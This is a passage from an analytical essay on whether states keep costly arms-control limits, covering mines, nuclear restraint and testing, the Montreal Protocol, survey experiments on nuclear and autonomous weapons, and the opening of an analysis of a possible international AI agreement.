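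In 2020 President Trump allowed American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and let regional commanders decide on their use, and in 2022 President Biden restored most of the old limits, according to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group. In late 2024 Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, whose infantry was losing ground. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic restrictions again. According to the campaigners' 2026 report, described in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The mine treaty would not forbid antivehicle mines, but the system that researchers think the Americans used can also scatter antipersonnel mines.

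The stigma probably did restrain the United States to some extent. Biden's officials described the transfers to Ukraine as a limited exception, which they would not have needed to do if they had felt no embarrassment. But the United States abandoned that restraint once a partner badly needed the weapon. Two other states outside the ban never showed much restraint. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaigners began reporting in 1999, and Russia has used them on a vast scale in Ukraine.

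The division between members and non-members is even clearer for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the convention in 2008. The states that used them in the latest reporting period, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, are all outside it. Russia has long argued that the weapons are lawful and that only their misuse causes humanitarian problems, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) reports that Israel has started making them again. The members' record is limited evidence that the convention restrains them, because few of them have fought a war in which they would have wanted the weapon, and Lithuania, which feared that it might have to fight one,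 left the convention.

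## Hard cases: costly restraint that lasted

Armies that gave up antipersonnel mines had other ways to defend a border, but nothing fully replaces a nuclear weapon. Nuclear restraint is therefore a harder test of the claim that states escape burdensome limits. More than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, and only nine now have them. Most of the others stopped when they had barely begun development, but a few were close to having a bomb or already had one.

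### Sweden and Japan

Sweden was neutral, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and began nuclear weapons research in 1945. In 1954 its supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons. Military planners later wanted about a hundred small ones, mainly to use against an invasion, and researchers thought they could build the first by the mid-1960s.

The governing Social Democrats disagreed about the bomb. The party's women's federation opposed it in 1956, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, postponed the decision by funding only research into protection against nuclear attack, a category his government interpreted broadly. In 1957 slightly more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it, but by the mid-1960s opponents far outnumbered supporters. The armed forces had also realised that a bomb would compete with new aircraft for funding.

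The United States refused to help Sweden build a bomb and supplied reactor fuel only for peaceful use. But in 1960 it adopted a policy of being ready to help defend Sweden against a Soviet attack. Swedish officers had secret contacts with NATO members and expected that help. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

By the Swedish military's own assessments, doing without the bomb would have been a heavy burden in the mid-1950s and a fairly light one in 1968. This fits the self-interest explanation, except that moral opposition helped to delay the decision until the burden had fallen. Without it, Sweden might have built a bomb before its generals lost interest.

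Japan had an explicit American promise of protection, which President Johnson repeated in January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test. A secret study for the Japanese cabinet's research office later concluded that Japan could build nuclear weapons but would isolate itself by doing so. Public feeling after Hiroshima and Nagasaki also favored restraint, so it is hard to say whether that or strategic interest mattered more. Japan also owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from reactor fuel, most of it stored in Britain and France. It could probably build a bomb fairly quickly if it lost faith in the United States, so it gives up less by abstaining than it would if the decision were irreversible.

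### South Africa

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after taking office in 1989. Technicians dismantled the six bombs, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the programme in March 1993.

Nobody paid South Africa to give up its bombs. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, its officials meant to reveal or test a bomb to frighten Western governments into intervening. They had apparently never planned to use one in combat. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw about 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Soviet threat was fading, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. They had also become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Domestic politics may have played a part too, since de Klerk was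 about to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), and some analysts suspect that his government did not want the ANC to inherit a nuclear arsenal.

Giving up South Africa's nuclear weapons was probably a small sacrifice by the time de Klerk did it. The evidence is weaker than for Sweden, because officials destroyed many of the programme's records and historians have to rely on what participants said later.

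### Ukraine and the Budapest assurances

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers on its territory. This was the third largest nuclear arsenal in the world, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*.

Ukraine had the weapons but could not use them. Under an agreement signed in Minsk that December, Russia took charge of them, and Ukraine could veto their use while they remained on its soil. Moscow kept the launch codes. In late 1992 Ukraine took over administrative management of the nuclear forces and claimed ownership of the warheads, but it still could not launch a missile. It had excellent missile engineers, and some specialists thought it could gain full control in a year or two. However, it had no plant for making or servicing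 warheads, and its missiles, built to reach the United States, were poorly suited to hitting nearby parts of Russia. The weapons Ukraine gave up would therefore have taken time and a great deal of money to turn into a real deterrent.

Ukrainian politicians disagreed about how much this was worth. Four years after the Chernobyl disaster, and before independence, parliament had pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons, partly to win international recognition. But in April 1993, 162 politicians signed a statement setting 13 conditions for ratifying START, including security assurances, help with dismantlement and compensation for the nuclear material. The same year, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it could not otherwise deter Russia.

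Ukraine was in no condition to hold out for long. Prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993, and the country depended on Russian fuel. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States promised money for dismantling missiles and bombers. In December Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised

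- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
- not to use economic coercion to subordinate it to their own interests
- to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if it suffered an attack, or the threat of one, with nuclear weapons
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear state
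- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

Ukraine wanted security guarantees, but American officials insisted on "assurances" because they took a guarantee to imply a duty to fight, like the one they had to NATO allies. No one promised to send troops, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking it.

Ukraine's last nuclear warheads had gone to Russia by 1996. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and refused to attend the consultations Ukraine requested. Vladimir Putin argued that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing, and his foreign minister said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. Neither argument fits the text of the Budapest Memorandum. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions, weapons and money, but did not fight.

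Ukraine's 1994 agreement to give up its nuclear weapons looks like an enormous sacrifice only in hindsight, and the fair test is what Ukrainians knew at the time. Many of them expected trouble from Russia, so the sacrifice was more than trivial, but keeping the weapons would have meant isolation, economic ruin and possibly an earlier attack. Payments and pressure together made disarmament the better choice for that government. The bargain had the weakness that Powell describes, since Ukraine handed over its weapons within two years in return for promises that Russia would be freer to break once the weapons were gone.

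Ukraine's conduct since 2014 is harder to explain, because it has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though a nuclear-armed state broke the bargain and invaded it. In October 2024 President Zelensky said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then clarified that it was choosing NATO. The same government openly broke the ban on antipersonnel mines. A norm against nuclear weapons may partly explain the difference, but mines are also quick to make, and Ukraine's backers tolerated them. A bomb would take years to build under Russian bombardment, and Ukraine could lose the Western weapons it fights with if it tried.

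### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. According to Good Morning America, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Since 1996, only India and Pakistan, both in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017, have openly tested. As with SALT II, governments have mostly observed the treaty even though it is not in force.

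This has been fairly easy for the United States. It carried out more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions to date, and its laboratories use data from them to check computer models of how a weapon behaves. They also test parts of the models with powerful lasers and by compressing plutonium with chemical explosives without setting off a chain reaction. If a model accurately reproduces old explosions, engineers can use it to judge whether an ageing warhead still works. American officials have concluded that they don't need explosive tests to keep the arsenal reliable, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

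China had carried out only about 45 tests when it stopped, so it has far fewer results to check its models against. Designs that differ from tested ones are also harder to trust, and China is developing new and smaller warheads (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026). Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. Equal restraint therefore preserves an unequal position, as the naval ratios of 1922 did. China may accept this because the alternative is a testing race against two countries with far more experience.

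India is perhaps the best example of costly restraint. It announced a moratorium on nuclear testing after its 1998 tests. One of its own scientists later said that its hydrogen bomb had not worked properly, and India cannot easily remove that doubt without another test. But India also benefited from the moratorium. In 2008, after it repeated its promise not to test, the countries that control nuclear exports let it buy reactors and fuel even though it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

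The halt came under strain in October 2025, when President Trump said he would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly setting off a very small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by decoupling, which usually means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The monitoring data are inconclusive. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that on-site inspectors could settle such disputes, but only if the treaty were in force. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled"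 Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

As of November 2026, none of the five established nuclear powers had openly resumed testing. Russia says it will not test unless another country does, and that it would then take "proportionate" countermeasures, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Russia still runs its 32 stations in the treaty's monitoring network. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told Kommersant that the network of 337 stations and laboratories was more than 90 percent complete.

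Most of this restraint comes from the threat of retaliation and the fact that new tests would help some countries more than others, but some of it probably comes from shame. Governments accused of testing deny it instead of defending it, and VCDNP (2026), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, reports that Russia presented its withdrawal of ratification as a response to the United States' failure to ratify. But shame did not stop American officials from discussing a test in 2020 as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

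### When the reward stopped

North Korea and Iran both accepted nuclear limits in exchange for something, and both eventually lost it.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1994: froze its plutonium programme | 2015: enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and kept a small stock |
| Promised reward | Two power reactors, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, better relations with Washington | Relief from sanctions |
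| Reward stops | November 2002: the United States and its partners suspend oil deliveries | May 2018: the United States leaves the deal and begins restoring sanctions |
| First response | December 2002: expels inspectors | July 2019: exceeds the limits on stock and enrichment |
| Later | January 2003: announces withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. October 2006: first test | April 2021: enriches to 60 percent |

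The oil deliveries stopped because the United States had accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea seems to have begun this work in the 1990s, while it was still receiving the oil, so the loss of the reward cannot explain all its cheating. It also had a grievance, because the reactors were due in 2003 but workers had poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Still, the plutonium freeze held for eight years under inspection and collapsed within weeks of the oil cut-off. In 1993, North Korea had given notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only that one remaining day, so other members had almost no time to respond.

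Iran waited longer. Inspectors found that it kept within the deal's main limits for a year after the United States left, while European governments looked for ways to keep trading with it. Those efforts achieved little, and in May 2019 Washington ended the last sanctions exemptions for countries buying Iranian oil. Iran then broke the limits in stages, saying it would reverse each step if the sanctions relief returned. This looks like a state using a breach to recover the benefits it was promised. But Iran's later moves went well beyond that, and an EU statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said there was no credible civilian justification for its highly enriched uranium.

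By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and UN sanctions returned that autumn.

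Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). A waiver was a weak reward for Iran, which had already lost sanctions relief once when the American president changed. But the memorandum soon collapsed because of a separate dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December a Qatari mediator was still trying to revive the talks while the United States blockaded Iran's ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

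In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any penalty there, voted against (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). In the quarter before the board met again in November, inspectors saw only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026)). Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over, and suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. This is an unusually plain example of the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. This argument would also be a convenient excuse if Iran were hiding the uranium.

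Iran says it still meets its obligations, and it had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the end of November. IAEA director Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran may be holding back, or it may be unable to rebuild under the threat of more bombing. It may also be working elsewhere, since nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium.

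### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs were worth billions of dollars a year, but almost every country has stopped making them for ordinary uses. The economist Scott Barrett explains this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) without assuming that governments were unusually virtuous.

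For rich countries, the benefits of the cuts far exceeded the costs. Before the protocol took effect, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States $21 billion and produce about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Large chemical companies were also developing substitutes and could expect to profit from them once CFCs were illegal.

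Poorer countries had less reason to join. Barrett argues that members changed this by banning trade with outsiders in CFCs and some products containing them. In an invented case, ten equal countries each lose 2 overall by giving up CFCs. Any two countries that trade the affected goods with each other gain 0.5 each, but members refuse to trade with outsiders. If m of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth gets 0.5m − 2 by joining and 0.5(9 − m) by staying out. Joining is better only if m is at least 7, so once seven countries are members, the other three want to join too.

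The protocol's drafters dealt with this by delaying its start until at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The trade threat was believable because carrying it out helped members by keeping their producers from moving abroad. From 1990, richer members also paid the added costs of poorer ones. In the invented case, paying a country 1 to join would lower the number of members needed from seven to six.

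The cheating that did occur fits this account. Russia missed its deadline for ending production in the 1990s, and stopped in 2000 after other countries paid to close the plants. From about 2013, air samples showed unexpected emissions of one CFC. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using the CFC because it was cheaper than the substitutes. Emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

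The Montreal Protocol is a weak counterexample because its limits looked like a large economic sacrifice but turned out to be in most members' interest. It is also an imperfect model for arms control, because a weapon often becomes more valuable to a country when its rival gives it up, and CFC use did not.

### How much do norms explain?

In the cases that lasted, governments usually had something to replace what they gave up, such as an ally's protection, a computer model or another chemical. Several also kept the means to reverse their decision. Japan has a stockpile of plutonium, South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs under inspection, and the United States, Russia and China have kept their nuclear test sites. Keeping these options makes restraint easier to accept but also easier to end.

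Continuing rewards worked better than promises made once. Japan can end its restraint if American protection fails, and India would risk its nuclear trade by testing a weapon. Ukraine had no similar leverage over Russia after 1996. But a continuing reward can also stop, as it did for North Korea and Iran, and each new administration in Washington may decide to end it.

The wars in Ukraine and Iran may make the next bargain harder. In the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), campaigners call both wars illegal attacks by nuclear-armed states on states without nuclear weapons, and cite them as evidence that states without these weapons need legally binding assurances. A government that watched both wars could reasonably conclude that it needs nuclear weapons rather than assurances.

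Norms had the most influence while governments were still deciding. They helped delay the Swedish bomb and shaped Ukraine's pledge of 1990, and they seem to make nuclear tests embarrassing even for states that never ratified the test ban. There is much less evidence that norms can keep a state within a limit once the reward for restraint has gone and the weapon looks necessary. None of these cases clearly shows a government keeping to a burdensome limit for decades when it had the means to escape, no substitute for what it gave up and no outside pressure. India comes closest, but it had nuclear trade to lose.

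## Survey experiments: does support for restraint depend on its price?

Survey experiments can isolate how support for restraint depends on the sacrifice it requires, because people are randomly assigned to read versions of a crisis story that differ only in that sacrifice. Treaty histories rarely allow this, since other things change along with the sacrifice. If the groups in an experiment are large enough and their answers differ widely, the change in the story is almost certainly the reason.

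Most of these experiments measure attitudes toward using a weapon, not owning or building one. The best known concern nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. Scholars who call this restraint a taboo think people have come to see nuclear use as unthinkable. If they are right, support for a nuclear strike should stay very low even when doing without one is a serious disadvantage.

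### Nuclear strikes

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a representative sample of Americans a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The president could attack the site with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either strike was expected to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success in every version of the story, but the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 percent, depending on the version.

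In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave survey respondents a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has attacked an American warship, and the United States can either invade, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another.

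In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a similar Iranian scenario in autumn 2024, but also varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. One version mentioned only political tensions and public opposition at home. The others gave death tolls from 100 to 40,000.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Share who preferred the nuclear strike |
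|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | Conventional strike's chance of success: 90%, 70%, 45% | 19%, 39%, 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Iranian civilians killed: 100,000, then 2 million | 56%, 48% |
| Slovic and colleagues, bomb kills 100,000 | American soldiers at risk: none mentioned, then 40,000 | 14%, 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues, bomb kills 2 million | American soldiers at risk: none mentioned, then 40,000 | 15%, 36% |

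Support for restraint falls as the sacrifice grows. When the nuclear weapon had no military advantage, about four in five Americans given the Syrian scenario rejected it, so they had some aversion to using it. But many accepted it when the conventional strike was less likely to work. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it mostly by its military usefulness.

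That conclusion describes the average respondent better than it describes many individuals. In the last version of the Syrian story, a conventional strike was half as likely as a nuclear one to stop al-Qaeda from getting a bomb, and nearly half the respondents still preferred it. In the Iranian scenario, half would have let 40,000 American soldiers die rather than kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. These people were willing to sacrifice a great deal for restraint, at least in a hypothetical scenario.

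Some of the respondents' reluctance was about killing civilians, whatever the weapon. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, their summary of the 2015 survey, Sagan and Valentino report that 67 percent preferred a conventional air strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 56 percent who preferred the nuclear strike. Making the weapon nuclear lowered support by 11 percentage points. In the later survey, raising the number of soldiers at risk from an unstated figure to 40,000 increased support by 36 points.

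The wording of the question also matters. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that fewer than half of respondents in the 2015 survey would themselves have chosen to kill 2 million civilians, but about 60 percent would have approved if the president had done so. A leader who abandons restraint may therefore face less opposition than people's own preferences suggest.

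### Why the same sacrifice can look different

One comparison in the 2024 survey is a problem for any simple version of the claim. In one scenario, a nuclear strike would reduce expected deaths among soldiers from 8,000 to zero. In another, it would reduce them from 20,000 to 12,000. Support for the strike was lower in the second scenario, although it would save 8,000 soldiers in both. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this, because people tend to value each life less as the total at risk rises.

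Personality also made a large difference. The researchers asked eight questions about punishment and related political views, such as whether respondents supported the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among the most punitive third or so, more than 40 percent would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers. Among the least punitive, 29 percent would have used the smaller bomb to save 40,000. If leaders differ as much as these respondents do, a change of president could matter more to a limit than a large change in the military disadvantage of keeping it.

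The size of the effect also depends on who answers. In 2015 a majority preferred the nuclear strike when 20,000 soldiers were at risk, but in 2024 only half did when 40,000 were. The 2024 respondents were paid volunteers on an online platform, and the researchers had asked for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the two surveys do not show that Americans have become more cautious. The group that read nothing about military deaths also answered a month after the others. The steady rise in support for the strike as military deaths increase from 100 to 40,000 is better evidence than the exact percentages.

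Support is much lower in other scenarios. A study of Americans, Japanese and South Koreans by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. Attitudes also don't always change when a real war raises the stakes. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries was stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. However, Russians may not have thought the war made those weapons more useful, and people in wartime Russia may be careful about what they tell pollsters.

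### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) ran two experiments to test whether this opposition depended on the circumstances. Americans were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

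Both results fit the self-interest explanation, since a rival's programme and danger to one's own soldiers each make restraint more burdensome. But in a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people also became more supportive of the weapons when the question presented the issue as one of costs and benefits instead of morality. He said the wording raised support even when people read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

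Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) criticised Horowitz's study, but the two were partly asking different questions. Carpenter wanted to know whether the weapons offend people's moral sense, which some lawyers think bears on the weapons' legality, while Horowitz wanted to know whether people would still object under pressure. A person can sincerely think a weapon wrong and still want it once an enemy has it, as many did with gas in the First World War.

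Soldiers' views are harder to explain by self-interest, since the weapons are supposed to protect them. Carpenter (2013) reports in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that veterans, military families and serving personnel were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. They may doubt that the machines would work, or want to keep control of decisions to kill.

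### Does a legal promise change the answer?

Several experiments test whether people support a policy less after learning that it would break a legal commitment. Michael Tomz found in 2008 that Americans were less likely to support a policy, such as cutting off trade with a repressive government, if they read that it would violate international law. In a 2013 study by Geoffrey Wallace, mentioning legal commitments modestly reduced support for torture. But in a 2016 study by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, arguments that torture violates international or constitutional law did not reduce support for it by a statistically significant amount.

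Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reused the Iranian scenario and found that reminding people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians lowered support for bombing the city (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025, *Atomic responsiveness*). In another study cited there, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells lowered support for a nuclear strike by vividly describing the aftermath. So some of the people who abandon restraint in these surveys may not have thought about the rules or the victims.

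Legal commitments seem to have changed opinion less than military advantage did in the nuclear experiments, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the nuclear scenarios involved saving up to 40,000 lives, while the legal experiments mostly concerned smaller stakes. In their 2016 study of American drone strikes, Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that legal criticism influenced the public more than arguments about whether the strikes worked. The law may matter most when the sacrifice is moderate. To test this, researchers would have to vary the legal commitment and the military advantage in the same scenario. If the law lowered support by 10 points when 100 soldiers were at risk but by only 2 when 40,000 were, that would suggest a treaty affects public opinion mainly when complying requires little sacrifice.

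Schwartz (2024) found that Americans were surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allies and partners. An ally considering a nuclear strike might therefore expect less punishment from American voters than a strong taboo would imply.

### Do officials listen?

Voters do not order nuclear strikes, so their survey answers matter only if decision-makers hold similar views or are influenced by them. The similarity is doubtful, since elites in earlier research cited by Smetana and colleagues strongly resisted using nuclear weapons even when these had major military advantages. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate how readily a government would give up restraint.

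There is better evidence that public opinion influences policymakers. Smetana and colleagues asked British parliamentarians, and British and American government employees in policy roles, to imagine advising their country's leader. In the scenario, Iran has killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops in an attack that included nerve agents. A nuclear response has a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a conventional one has a moderate chance. The researchers kept these odds fixed and varied only the result of a poll, which showed 81 percent of the public either supporting or opposing a nuclear response.

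| Who answered | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposes it | If the public supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 420 American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| 406 British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| 103 British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because so few took part. Similar experiments on conventional force found effects of about the same size, including 16 points among members of Israel's parliament and 15 among American military officers. Public opinion mattered less in the scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Support for nuclear retaliation rose by only 9 to 11 points, and the increase was statistically significant only among British government employees.

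This suggests that public opinion can weaken or strengthen a constraint before anyone has broken it, but has less influence afterwards. The experiment probably overstates how much opinion would matter in a real crisis. Opinion is rarely as lopsided as 81 percent, leaders also hear from generals and allies, and the government employees were not senior advisers. Even with the public strongly in favour, most of the parliamentarians did not say they were likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

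### Would people support an AI agreement?

Surveys on AI mostly find support for restraint. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Respondents compared policies with randomly combined features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international to national rules.

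But people who like international rules in general may not accept a limit on their own country. Americans surveyed for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) rated American dominance in AI as very important and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance, yet still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI. A serious agreement could force them to choose between American dominance and international governance, because a cap that China would accept might also limit the American lead.

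In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This is evidence that most voters still support stricter rules when the question mentions a sacrifice. It doesn't show how much mentioning the sacrifice reduces support, because that requires a comparison group that is asked the same question without the sacrifice. "Might lose its lead" is also vague, so some respondents may have thought the risk was small.

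The most relevant question on military AI comes from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Respondents read arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who use them anyway. Afterwards, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024.

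This result and Horowitz's finding that people want autonomous weapons when rivals have them can both be right. In the notation used earlier, a country that is alone in refusing the weapons gets S, the worst payoff, while a treaty that both sides keep gives it C. Many Americans may reject restraint by their own side alone but accept it if the enemy is also bound. Their support would then depend heavily on whether they trusted the enforcement agency. In surveys, people in the United States and China trusted each other's governments least on AI.

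Support also varies considerably from question to question. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority*. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Differences between the policies explain part of this 19-point range, but it is as large as many of the effects that experimenters attribute to military advantage or law.

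Arguments can also increase support for restraint. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier American experiment in which respondents read different messages before saying whether their country should invest more in military AI. Most messages had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race lowered agreement that it should by 27 percent. That warning concerned what people might gain from an arms control agreement, whereas most of the nuclear experiments varied only the sacrifices that restraint would require.

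A stronger test of support for an AI agreement would vary both its cost to households and the risk of cheating. Researchers could tell some respondents that a limit would cost the average household $100 a year and others that it would cost $2,000. Within each group, they could vary the stated chance that China could cheat for a year without detection. They could also vary the size of the danger the limit would prevent. If support fell with the household cost but not with the chance of cheating, negotiators seeking voters' support would have more reason to worry about the economic burden than about inspections.

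## Models of an AI agreement: what AI's value does to the incentives

Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would give up some of its income and military uses, and some of the strategic advantage they hope it will bring. No such agreement exists, so much of the argument about whether one could last relies on formal models. The results depend heavily on how valuable and how dangerous the modellers assume AI is.

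### What governments would give up

Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and spending has risen steeply since. But most of the economic value at stake lies in the future. Finke assumes that the parties to an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. It also cites sceptics, who reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they add to growth.

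A limit would give up only part of this value, and less than a full pause would. Finke's example is a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a system. Companies could still sell their existing models and keep improving new ones through better data and algorithms.

AI also has far more uses than the weapons states have limited before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Unlike scrapping a missile, capping frontier AI would affect banks and hospitals, so more ministries and companies would have reason to oppose it.

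The armed forces would also object to a cap on AI training, because frontier AI is dual-use and the cap would restrict their projects along with commercial ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and software that already assigns tasks to drones. The US Defense Department wants AI to sort battlefield information for its commanders, and plans to include nuclear command and control in the same project.

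The most a country might give up by limiting AI is the hope of a decisive lead. Some writers think that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. It might, for instance, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect rivals to catch up quickly by spying. Nobody can settle the question in advance, but a government that believes a decisive lead is possible will see even a short pause as a great sacrifice.

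### What would make restraint easier

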